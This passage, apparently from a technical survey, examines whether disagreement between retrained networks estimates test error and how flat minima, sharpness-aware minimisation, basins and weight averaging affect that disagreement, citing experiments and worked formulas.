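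But a straight agreement line does not guarantee an accurate estimate of test error. Changing the true labels of the shifted data would change every network's accuracy without moving the agreement line. The method depends on a regularity in real datasets that nobody has fully explained, and that regularity seems to depend on the type of model too. Random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and linear models trained directly on the images often had straight agreement lines, but with different slopes and intercepts from their accuracy lines.

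### Fine-tuned foundation models

Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. If several copies start from the same pretrained weights and train only briefly, they may make the same mistakes on unfamiliar data. Their agreement would then fall too little to reflect the rise in test error when the data shift.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this by varying one source of randomness at a time. One experiment trained only a new final layer on top of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures. The copies differed in the layer's starting weights, the order of the training data, or which 10% of the data they saw. Two others fine-tuned all the weights of small language models. The table shows the average error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score.

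| What differed between the copies | CLIP on corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs from a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the final layer | 14.6% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the data | 37.0% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the data | 35.9% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Only different starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two sources of variation between networks, agreement on the shifted data stayed close to agreement on the familiar data while accuracy dropped, so the method overestimated accuracy.

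This contrasts with training from scratch, where Summers and Dinneen found that different sources of randomness work about equally well. It also contradicts the usual advice that different training data give the most varied networks. The paper offers no theory for the result but notes that the choice of source mattered less when fine-tuning changed all the weights. That fits the idea that copies need to move far from their common starting point before they make different errors.

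Combining several base models also worked. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and related models lay on one accuracy line, and their agreement line matched it. On the Reddit questions, ALine-D was off by 3.6%, the confidence threshold by 19.1% and plain agreement by 26.6%. On ImageNetV2, however, the confidence threshold was more accurate than ALine-D, with an error of 3.0% compared with 8.4%.

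These comparisons leave out shifts on which the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less. The language models had at most seven billion parameters, and the method failed on pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned. It is therefore unclear whether the method would work for today's leading systems, which people mostly use by prompting.

### Why different runs make the same mistakes

Starting from the same pretrained weights is one reason networks make the same errors, as the experiments with data order suggest, but it can't be the only one. On PACS, Jiang and colleagues also trained networks from random weights. After training on photographs, these networks got 78% of the sketches wrong but disagreed on only 24%. Pretraining often brought disagreement closer to error. For networks trained on art and tested on cartoons, the gap was 7 points with pretraining and 16 without it. Pretraining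 also halved the error in that case, so there was less error to underestimate, but it clearly doesn't always widen the gap.

Language models can also agree when they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. In one benchmark, two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, the figure was more than 99%. Agreement on wrong answers was generally higher between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. If that pattern continues, agreement between models will become a weaker sign that they are right as models improve.

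Gorbett and colleagues measured how much such correlation matters. They gave true and false claims to 15 open-weight models and read each model's verdict from its answer or from a probe, a simple linear classifier applied to its internal activity. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

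Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, that rises to 8.8%, and disagreement would expose only 56% of either model's errors. The measured figure was lower, at about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

Choosing models from different families helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families than within them. A common developer or architecture therefore explains only a small part of the shared errors.

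Comparing more models exposes more errors but doesn't show which answer is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All these studies compare different models. Retrained copies of one model have even more in common, so they probably share at least as many errors.

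Wrong labels in the training data can also make disagreement misjudge test error, and their effect depends on whether they follow a pattern. If the wrong labels are random, each run may mislabel new data at random too, as in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment with relabelled cats. Two runs that each mislabel a random 30% of cats disagree on 42% of them, so disagreement overestimates the error. If annotators instead mislabel one recognisable kind of cat, such as hairless ones, every run can learn the same mistake, and disagreement won't reveal it.

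Wrong labels in the test set also create a harmless gap between disagreement and measured test error. If 2% of the test labels are wrong, two perfect networks will appear to have 2% error but never disagree, so disagreement is closer to their true error of zero. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark of whether language models can write code with a required running time, notes that such mistakes lower every model's score and largely cancel when comparing two models.

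Label noise doesn't seem to explain most of the shared errors among language models. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, the errors of one type of probe had a correlation of 0.36 on a curated set of statements with almost no wrong labels, but only 0.19 on the noisiest dataset.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In Jiang, Baek and Kolter's model of feature learning, nearly all networks learn the most frequent features. A frequent feature that becomes misleading on new data would therefore mislead nearly all of them at once, so shortcuts could be especially hard to detect from disagreement. This would fit the failures on PACS, since colour and texture help to identify objects in photographs but are mostly missing from sketches.

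The evidence for this is indirect. Lockfisch and colleagues interpret their networks' unanimous wrong diagnoses as a shared systematic bias, but they didn't identify the features responsible, and all their networks started from the same pretrained weights. A direct test would be to plant a shortcut in the training data, remove it from the test data, and compare disagreement with error in networks trained from scratch.

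## How flatness is measured and how it could affect disagreement

Flatter minima could reduce disagreement if retrained networks ended up near each other in one wide basin. Whether this happens depends on what sharpness measures and how far apart the weights are after retraining.

### Measures of sharpness

Most measures start from the Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives of the training loss L with respect to the weights w. The slope at a minimum is zero, so a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by approximately

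$$L(w+\delta)-L(w)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

Each eigenvector of H is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Four measures are common:

- The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the steepest direction. A step of length r in that direction raises the loss by about ½λ_max r².
- The trace, Tr(H), is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Independent random noise of variance v in every weight raises the loss by about ½v Tr(H) on average.
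- Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in the loss within a radius ρ of the current weights, or max L(w+ε) − L(w) over all changes ε of length at most ρ. For a small radius around a minimum, it is about ½λ_max ρ².
- Adaptive sharpness is also a largest rise, but it limits the change in each weight relative to that weight's size.

The Hessian of a network with millions of weights is too large to store. In *The instabilities of large learning rate training*, Wang and Roberts (2023) compute only its products with chosen vectors, which is enough to find the largest eigenvalues.

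Different measures of flatness can rank the same two minima in opposite orders. Suppose one minimum has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0 in 999 others, while a second has a curvature of 1 in all 1,000 directions. The first is 100 times sharper by largest eigenvalue but ten times flatter by trace. Josz (2025) remarks in *On the geometry of flat minima* that flatness still has no commonly agreed definition.

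### One step of sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) comes from Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Ordinary training minimises L(w), whereas SAM minimises the worst loss within a radius ρ:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon).$$

Finding the worst point exactly would be slow, so SAM approximates it by a single step uphill. One SAM step works as follows:

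1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch at the current weights w.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at this new point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary downhill step, using the gradient from the new point.

Each step of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much compute as a step of SGD. Foret and colleagues found that a radius of 0.05 was a good default.

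For example, the loss ½(10a² + b²) is ten times as curved in direction a as in direction b. At a = 0.1 and b = 1, the gradient is 1 in both directions. With a radius of 0.1, SAM's uphill move adds 0.071 to each weight, which raises the gradient to 1.71 in direction a and 1.07 in direction b. The SAM step is therefore 71% longer than the ordinary step in the sharp direction and 7% longer in the flat one.

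### The same function can be flat or sharp

Sharpness depends on a network's weights, while disagreement between networks depends only on the functions they compute. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that sharpness can change greatly while the function stays the same. The argument concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights going into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every input.

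The smallest example has two weights: f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁x). Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with a target of 1, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 fits the example perfectly, and the Hessian there is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&1\\1&w_1^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

One of its eigenvalues is 0 and the other is w₁² + w₂², so λ_max equals the trace. The table compares three such networks, with a radius of 0.05 for the last two measures.

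| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Largest eigenvalue | Worst-case sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 10, 0.1 | 100 | 0.125 | 0.0026 |
| 0.05, 20 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.0026 |

All three networks compute relu(x), so they never disagree, although one is 200 times as sharp as another. In the last row, a change of 0.05 can reduce the first weight to zero, and the network then outputs zero for every input. Dinh and colleagues use the same construction to show that for every minimum of a ReLU network, there is another minimum that is equally good but has high worst-case sharpness. They also prove that λ_max has no upper limit among these equally good minima, and that in deeper networks many eigenvalues can be large at once.

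By the same argument, raw sharpness can't determine how often retrained networks disagree. If two retrained ReLU networks give different labels to 15% of test images, rescaling can make the flatter one as sharp as the other, or a thousand times sharper, without changing the disagreement rate.

Flatness could still be related to disagreement in practice, because nobody rescales networks this way during normal training. Granziol (2020) makes a similar point about generalisation in *Flatness is a False Friend*, noting that rescaling can change the gradient as drastically as the Hessian, yet training with gradients works well.

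Adaptive sharpness avoids the rescaling problem. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define it as

$$\max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon)-L(w),$$

where, in the simplest version, T_w is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. A weight of 10 can then change 100 times as much as a weight of 0.1. In the two-weight example, relative changes of δ₁ and δ₂ turn the output for x = 1 into (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂), whatever the original weights were. This is why the last column of the table is constant. Kwon and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling of this kind that leaves the loss unchanged.

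### Confidence also changes sharpness

Granziol's own objection to flatness concerns cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. With two classes, let p be that probability and let z be the raw score of the right class minus the raw score of the other. The curvature of the loss with respect to z is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.105 at z = 2 to 0.018 at z = 4.

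Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doubles every margin without changing any predicted label. An example that had a margin of 2 then contributes only a sixth as much curvature as before. Curvature also tends to fall in deeper networks as training drives the loss towards zero, because it shrinks exponentially with the margins but grows only polynomially with the weights.

Adaptive sharpness doesn't remove this effect, because doubling all the weights changes the loss. In the linear example, the curvature with respect to a relative change in the weights is z²p(1 − p), which falls from 0.42 to 0.28 when the weights double.

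Granziol tested the effect with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. In a linear classifier of handwritten digits, increasing the penalty from 0 to 0.0005 raised the largest eigenvalue from 12.3 to 15.8 and validation accuracy from 93.5% to 94.1%, so the sharper solution was slightly more accurate. A linear classifier with this loss has no separate minima, so the difference in sharpness can't come from reaching different basins.

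A training method that makes networks more confident can therefore seem to have found a flatter basin. To compare sharpness with disagreement fairly, researchers have to use networks with similar training losses, or at least report the losses.

### How flatness could reduce disagreement inside one basin

As an illustration, suppose that several copies of a network end training in the same basin and differ only by small random amounts in their weights. Consider one test example with two possible labels. Let m be the copies' average logit margin in favour of the more common label, and let s be the standard deviation of this margin between copies. If the margins follow a normal distribution, a copy gives the less common label with probability

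$$F=\Phi(-m/s),$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Two copies disagree with probability 2F(1 − F). With m = 1, this is 27% at s = 1 and 4% at s = 0.5. Copies with a large average margin can disagree often if s is also large, because only the ratio m/s matters.

To see how flatness could affect disagreement, suppose only one direction in weight space matters. Let a be the change in the margin per unit of movement in this direction, and v the variance of the copies' positions along it. The variance of the margin across copies is then s² = a²v. With squared loss and a perfect fit, the curvature of the training loss is proportional to a² if training and test examples are about equally sensitive to the weights.

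If the scatter v is fixed, quartering the curvature halves both a and s, and disagreement at m = 1 falls from 27% to 4%. If the scatter is inversely proportional to the curvature, quartering the curvature quadruples v. The network is then half as sensitive to its weights, but the weights vary twice as much, so disagreement stays at 27%.

The two-weight networks show why the scatter of the weights matters. In this example, a positive output for x = 1 counts as one label and any other output as the other, and each weight receives independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 16% of the noisy copies of the network with weights 10 and 0.1 will have a negative second weight, so two copies disagree about 27% of the time. Copies of the network with weights 1 and 1 practically never disagree. But if the noise is instead 10% of each weight, the two networks are equally stable. Sharpness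 therefore affects disagreement here, even though both original networks compute the same function, but only if the noise doesn't scale with the weights.

### How far training scatters the weights

A simple model of SGD shows when each case applies. Let δ_t be the distance from the minimum at step t in a direction with curvature h. With learning rate η and random gradient noise ξ_t of variance c, the next distance is

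$$\delta_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)\,\delta_t+\eta\,\xi_t.$$

In the long run, the variance of δ settles at

$$v=\frac{\eta c}{h(2-\eta h)}.$$

When ηh is small, the variance of the scatter is about ηc/(2h), where η is the learning rate, h is the curvature and c is the variance of the gradient noise. If the gradient noise is equally large in flat and sharp directions, this variance is inversely proportional to the curvature, and flatness has no effect on disagreement. If the variance of the gradient noise is proportional to the curvature, the scatter doesn't depend on the curvature, and flatness reduces disagreement.

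With squared loss, the noise should grow with the curvature. The gradient for one example is its remaining error multiplied by a. If all examples have errors of similar size, the variance of this gradient is proportional to a², as is the curvature. But the noise also disappears as the errors approach zero. In this model, copies of a network that fits its training data perfectly should therefore settle at a minimum instead of scattering around it.

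Sharpness matters in both cases when ηh is close to 2, the limit at which the minimum becomes unstable. The scatter grows without bound as ηh approaches 2, so a somewhat flatter minimum could give much more stable predictions. However, the linear model is least reliable near this limit, where the weights move far from the minimum.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei proposed in 2017 that SGD can act as approximate Bayesian inference, which produces a probability distribution over weights instead of a single best setting. With n training examples and little prior information, the variance of this distribution in a direction with curvature h is about 1/(nh). If retrained networks were random draws from this distribution, they would vary more in flatter directions, and that would cancel out the smaller effect of weight changes in those directions.

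With many directions, the result depends on the effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions that the training data determine. Wang and Roberts treat each direction of unusually high curvature as one "effective" parameter. The standard Bayesian formula is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{n\lambda_i}{n\lambda_i+\alpha},$$

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and α is the strength of the prior preference for small weights. A direction counts as 0.99 if nλ_i is 100 times α, and as 0.999 if it is 1,000 times α. Directions with very little curvature count as almost nothing.

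For squared loss with unit-variance noise and a near-perfect fit, s² averages N_eff/n over the training examples. The spread in predictions therefore depends on how many directions are sharp, and hardly at all on how sharp they are. Eliminating some of the sharpest directions would reduce the spread, but making them a little flatter would barely change it.

This result holds for training examples, but disagreement concerns test examples. A test prediction may depend on a direction in which the training loss is almost flat. The training data then barely constrain the weights in that direction, so copies can differ widely. In that case, flatness could increase disagreement.

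*Deep Ensembles* describes something similar on a larger scale. A curved path through weight space connected two independently trained networks. Along this path, the loss stayed low and accuracy was nearly constant, but the predictions changed.

Real SGD probably lies between the two cases, since its noise changes during training and the learning rate usually falls before the scatter can settle. *Deep Ensembles* gives a rough idea of how much the scatter matters. In one experiment, it fitted a normal distribution to each weight's recent values near the end of a CIFAR-10 training run, then drew new networks from these distributions. The table below shows the divergence between the networks' probabilities on the unfamiliar SVHN images, calculated with the same formula in every row.

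| How the networks differed | Jensen-Shannon figure |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Checkpoints from one run | 0.153 |
| Draws that kept the main correlations between weights | 0.087 |
| Draws that treated each weight separately | 0.034 |

Scatter around the end of one run thus produced between a tenth and a quarter of the divergence between separate runs. *Deep Ensembles* found the same pattern in predicted labels on ordinary test images. Separate runs disagreed more than samples from one run, and the gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks. Even if flatness eliminated the scatter around the end of each run, most of the divergence between separate runs would probably remain.

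### Separate seeds usually reach different basins

The usual test of whether two networks share a basin is linear mode connectivity, which measures the error at points along the straight line between their weights. The error barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error at its two ends.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used this test to find out when in training a network's final basin is determined. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random crops and flips. They counted the copies as connected if the barrier was below two percentage points.

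When the copies separated at the start of training, all but the smallest network had a large barrier, with error rising to the level of random guessing. Copies of a 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier had to share the first 3% of training to end up connected. Copies of two ImageNet classifiers had to share 16% and 20%. These copies began with identical weights, so networks trained from separate seeds, which also start from different weights, should be even less likely to reach the same basin. In *Deep Ensembles*, the weight vectors of networks with different starting weights were nearly at right angles.

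Local flatness describes the loss around one minimum and doesn't measure the height of barriers elsewhere or the predictions in the next basin. Kwok and colleagues also found that local theory poorly predicts how training runs separate. Under the linear model of training, the distance between two slightly different copies of a network could grow exponentially, but it didn't in their experiments. Distance and barrier height were strongly correlated in some settings but not in general. A larger change to the weights moved networks into another basin even when ordinary training noise could not.

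### Sharing a basin doesn't guarantee agreement

Frankle and colleagues measured disagreement by counting the examples that their copies classified differently. For ordinary networks, copies that shared a basin disagreed on about as many examples as copies that did not.

The result was different for sparse networks, which had most of their weights removed. In a 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 16.8% of its weights left, copies that separated at the start of training had about 11% error and disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images. Copies that separated after 1,000 steps shared a basin, had 8.5% error and disagreed on only about 350 images. The ratio of disagreement to error fell from 1.0 to about 0.4, so the improvement in accuracy can't account for all of the drop in disagreement.

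Ordinary copies may still disagree partly because they are far apart even inside a basin. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the final distance between connected copies was more than half the distance the network travels in a whole training run. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) examined sets of connected networks, including one of more than 300, and found that they spread out in as many directions as their number allowed. The illustration above covers only small, nearly linear changes, so it doesn't describe networks this far apart.

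This also explains an apparent conflict with *Deep Ensembles*, which found that networks sampled from one run made similar predictions. It sampled them close to a single path through weight space, whereas Frankle and colleagues' copies went through almost all of training separately. Kwok and colleagues mention a related 2024 finding by Lion and colleagues that a single basin can contain as much diversity as several basins.

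Summers and Dinneen found that sharing the first tenth of training hardly reduced the variation in accuracy between runs. This also fits, since by then the runs were probably bound to end up in the same basin.

### Reordering the neurons

Some basins differ only in the order of their neurons. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which compute the same function if each neuron keeps its connections. Two classifiers that compute the same function could therefore lie in different places in weight space and have a high barrier between them without disagreeing on any input.

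Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most barriers between separately trained networks come from this permutation symmetry and would disappear if one network's neurons were reordered to match the other's. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) supports this for some networks. Its three matching algorithms can connect large image classifiers without a barrier, although narrow networks remain an exception. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for a family of linear networks, reordering can connect perfect solutions that no path connected before.

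*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) warns against concluding that all runs share one basin, because most of the evidence concerns pairs of networks. An order of network A's neurons that matches it to network B may not match it to network C. The paper found that barriers among three networks fell as the networks got wider, but this is only early evidence that one order could match a network to all the others.

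Reordering never changes a prediction, so two networks that disagree on 15% of images before the matching disagree on the same 15% afterwards. When the matching removes the barrier completely, the two networks share a basin but still disagree as much as networks trained from any two seeds. The presence or absence of a barrier is therefore weak evidence of whether two networks disagree.

### What favouring flat minima could change

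A training method could also affect disagreement by changing which minima the runs can reach. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, compare the minima that are dynamically stable under the two methods. Gradient descent on all the training data at once is stable if every curvature λ is below 2/η. For SAM, they replace λ with a larger effective curvature, which gives the condition

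$$\lambda+\frac{\rho}{\alpha}\lambda^2<\frac{2}{\eta},$$

where α now stands for the length of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent tolerates curvatures up to 20. If ρ/α is 0.05, SAM tolerates them only up to about 12.4. The analysis treats α as a constant, although the gradient changes during real training and shrinks near a minimum, so such figures are only a guide.

Chang and Khanna contrast SAM with a method that adds random noise to the weights before computing each gradient. The noise makes the weights leave unstable minima faster and keeps them moving within a limited region around stable ones, but it doesn't change which minima are stable. SAM rules out some sharp minima altogether. With fewer minima to reach, networks trained from different seeds could agree more, but not if the remaining minima still give different predictions.

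An experiment by Wang and Roberts suggests that a method can make minima flatter while also separating the runs further. They trained networks on small clothing images with different learning rates, starting from the same weights. Training became unstable at a rate of about 0.03, and runs with more unstable episodes later reached a lower maximum sharpness. At a rate of 0.05, the sharpest directions remained very similar to those of a slow, stable run, but from about 0.20 they were extremely different. High learning rates thus led to both flatter regions and new solutions, though the experiment didn't compare seeds.

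SAM may also affect disagreement through the features that networks learn. Chang and Khanna's analysis depends on coherence, which measures how much the loss curves in the same directions for different training examples. In a two-layer network, a solution that uses common features for many examples has high coherence, while one that memorises each example with its own neuron has no shared directions. They conclude that SGD favours coherent solutions and SAM favours them more strongly.

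In Jiang, Baek and Kolter's model, disagreement comes from rare features, so a method that steers training towards common features could make networks trained with different seeds agree more often. If those common features are shortcuts, the networks could also agree more often on mistakes. This is a conjecture, since Chang and Khanna don't measure disagreement.

If SAM reduces disagreement, flatness may not be the reason. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found two-layer networks for which some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, yet methods that minimise sharpness still reach solutions that generalise well. Something other than low sharpness must explain the good generalisation in those cases, and the same could be true of any effect SAM has on disagreement.

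## What happens to disagreement when training favours flat minima

When SAM trains networks towards flatter minima, they tend to agree with each other more, and their disagreement falls faster than their error. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff* by training ensembles of three networks with SAM, using a different radius ρ for each ensemble. A larger radius generally leads to flatter minima.

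The networks were 18-layer image classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 100,000 training pictures. Each ensemble had three networks, trained separately with the same radius. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Lu and colleagues tried eight radii between 0.01 and 0.3. They measured adaptive sharpness on the training data, using 100 batches of five pictures, and the DER (disagreement divided by error) on artificially corrupted pictures.

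On all three datasets, the flatter networks had a lower DER and were individually more accurate on the corrupted pictures. The disagreement rate is the DER multiplied by the error, so it must have been lower too.

Lu and colleagues found the same trend on CIFAR-10 when they measured diversity by the variance of the networks' outputs or the KL divergence between them instead of the DER, and when they used two other versions of sharpness. The DER is the most convincing of the three diversity measures here because it is the only one that doesn't depend on how confident the networks are.

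As sharpness fell, the DER fell more steeply in narrow networks and in sparse ones, which have had many of their weights removed. This fits Frankle and colleagues' finding that sharing a basin greatly reduced disagreement between sparse networks but hardly affected disagreement between ordinary ones. But Lu and colleagues didn't test whether SAM brought their networks into a shared basin.

Their approach draws on *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021), in which Yang and colleagues argue that no single property of the loss landscape is enough to explain how well a network generalises, and that one also has to look at how similar separately trained networks are.

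These experiments are good evidence that SAM lowers the DER, but weaker evidence that flatness is the reason. Changing SAM's radius also changes how fast a network converges and possibly which features it learns, and the experiments did not separate these effects from the effect of flatness.

### What a falling ratio means

Suppose ordinary training gives an error of 5% and a disagreement rate of 5%, so the DER is 1, and SAM reduces the error to 4% and the DER to 0.8. The disagreement rate is then 3.2%. Someone who used disagreement to estimate error would conclude that SAM had removed 36% of the errors, when it had removed 20%.

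This bias changes with the training method, so it distorts comparisons between methods more than a constant bias would. Disagreement therefore makes flatter training look better than it is. Flatter training can also make disagreement a better or worse estimate of the true error. If the DER starts above 1, a small fall brings disagreement closer to the true error, while a fall from 1 or below takes it further away.

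The lower ratio also means the networks share a larger part of their errors. In a task with two classes, the share of one network's errors that the other also makes is 1 − DER/2, which rises from 50% to 60% in the example above. The proportion of examples that both networks get wrong falls only from 2.5% to 2.4%, so SAM has mostly removed errors that only one of the two networks made.

Lower disagreement is good for reproducibility, since fewer people would get a different decision after retraining, but it is bad for ensembles, because a majority vote corrects a network's mistake only if enough of the other members avoid it. The DER limits how much voting can reduce the error, and in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, combining networks helped less as the DER fell.

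An ensemble of SAM networks can still perform better because its individual members are more accurate. The table shows the accuracy of three-member ensembles on corrupted images, averaged over five levels of corruption.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | SAM | SharpBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.8% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.7% | 51.3% | 52.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 29.6% | 30.8% | 32.1% |

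SharpBalance is Lu and colleagues' method for keeping some of the lost diversity. Each ensemble member applies SAM to the examples where the other members' loss is sharpest, judged by the size of each example's gradient, and trains normally on the rest. The members therefore flatten the loss on different examples. The extra calculations add only about 1% to the training time. Giving each member a different SAM radius was less effective, with 76.3% on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% on CIFAR-100, about the same as ordinary SAM.

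It also matters whether training reduces the sharpness of the whole ensemble or of its individual members. *Diversity-Aware Agnostic Ensemble of Sharpness Minimizers* (2024) warns that treating the ensemble as one network and applying SAM to its joint loss can reduce diversity. Applying SAM more strongly to the individual members improved the ensemble.

### What the theory explains

Lu and colleagues also prove a trade-off between sharpness and diversity for a linear model with quadratic loss, Gaussian data and noise-free labels. Runs differ only in their random starting weights. The proof uses a version of SAM that moves uphill by ρ times the gradient instead of by a fixed distance.

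Take two runs on the same data, and let δ_t be the difference between their weights at step t in a direction with curvature h. With learning rate η,

$$\delta_{t+1}=(1-\eta h-\eta\rho h^2)\,\delta_t.$$

Setting ρ to zero gives ordinary gradient descent. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and h = 2, each step multiplies the difference by 0.8 in ordinary training and by 0.6 in SAM. After three steps, 51% of the original difference remains with ordinary training and 22% with SAM. In a flat direction with h = 0.1, about 97% remains with either method. SAM thus reduces the effect of the starting weights faster, mainly in the sharp directions.

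The theorem has less to do with flat minima than its terms suggest, because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere and SAM can't reach a flatter region. Sharpness in the theorem is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the runs' average weights. It falls during training because the slope gets smaller as the weights approach the minimum. The same factor that brings the weights closer to the minimum also brings the runs closer to each other. Ordinary gradient descent would also reduce sharpness and bring the runs closer together if it ran for longer.

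Nor does the theorem account for the falling DER. According to the proof, the variance between runs and the expected squared test error are

$$\text{variance}=\phi\,\sigma^2,\qquad \text{error}=\phi\left(\sigma^2+\frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{d}\right),$$

where σ² is the variance of each starting weight, θ* is the vector of correct weights and d is the number of weights. SAM's radius and the number of steps affect only the common factor φ, which cancels when one divides the variance by the error. In the linear model, SAM therefore reduces diversity and error in exactly the same proportion. The lower ratio in real networks must come from something the model leaves out, such as several minima or learned features.

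Lu and colleagues' simulations agree closely with their formulas, but the simulations used only 3,000 random examples and 150 weights, so they test the algebra more than its relevance to deep networks. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian and quadratic assumptions may not hold in practice. A second theorem covers runs that each train on a random subset of the data. The subsets add another source of variance, which motivates SharpBalance.

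*On Statistical Properties of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), by Behdin and Mazumder, considers a different source of variation, random noise in the training labels. For a model with quadratic loss, it gives SAM's bias and variance after k steps. Bias depends on how much of the true signal the model hasn't yet learned, while variance depends on how much of the noise it has. In a direction with curvature h, the fraction of the noise that it has learned is

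$$1-(1-\eta h-\eta\rho h^2)^k.$$

With the same numbers as before, this is 49% after three steps of ordinary training and 78% after three steps of SAM. So for the same number of steps, SAM has lower bias but higher variance.

The two analyses predict opposite effects because one varies the starting weights and the other varies the label noise. Two SAM runs on the same data become more alike, since the influence of their starting weights fades sooner. If the label noise changes between runs, the models become less alike, because each fits more of its own noise. SAM could therefore reduce disagreement between seeds while increasing data instability. It is unclear how far this carries over to deep networks, and even in the linear model the difference disappears if both methods run until they converge.

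### Averaging the weights of one run

Weight averaging is another technique that researchers often connect with flat minima. Instead of keeping the last weights of a run, one keeps an average of the weights at many steps. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, studied a version that gives recent weights more influence. If w_t are the weights at step t, the average is

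$$\bar w_{t+1}=\alpha\,\bar w_t+(1-\alpha)\,w_{t+1},$$

where α is slightly below 1. The average doesn't affect the run itself, so it costs little beyond the memory for a second set of weights.

They trained three networks with different seeds in each setting and compared the final SGD weights with the averaged weights. They took the average when its validation loss was lowest, well before the end of training. Each cell in the table gives the SGD figure first, then the figure for the averaged weights. The DER is calculated from the error and disagreement.

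| Network and dataset | Error | Disagreement | DER | Jensen-Shannon figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.8% → 4.5% | 3.8% → 2.7% | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.02 → 0.01 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 22.4% → 21.9% | 18.8% → 11.7% | 0.84 → 0.53 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.9% → 18.1% | 15.7% → 8.9% | 0.83 → 0.49 | 0.10 → 0.06 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 27.2% → 27.9% | 23.7% → 20.1% | 0.87 → 0.72 | 0.68 → 0.13 |
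| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 34.0% → 32.9% | 29.4% → 15.4% | 0.86 → 0.47 | 0.85 → 0.14 |

On TinyImageNet, averaging the weights almost halved disagreement but reduced the error by only one percentage point. Disagreement underestimated the error by about a seventh without averaging and by more than half with it. VGG-16 became more consistent even though its accuracy fell slightly.

Averaging also improved the calibration of each network's probabilities. On TinyImageNet, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 13.1 to 7.1 percentage points. But disagreement and error were further apart after averaging. They would be equal if the votes of retrained networks were calibrated, so those votes must still have been badly calibrated. Better calibration of single networks therefore does not guarantee that disagreement will estimate their error well.

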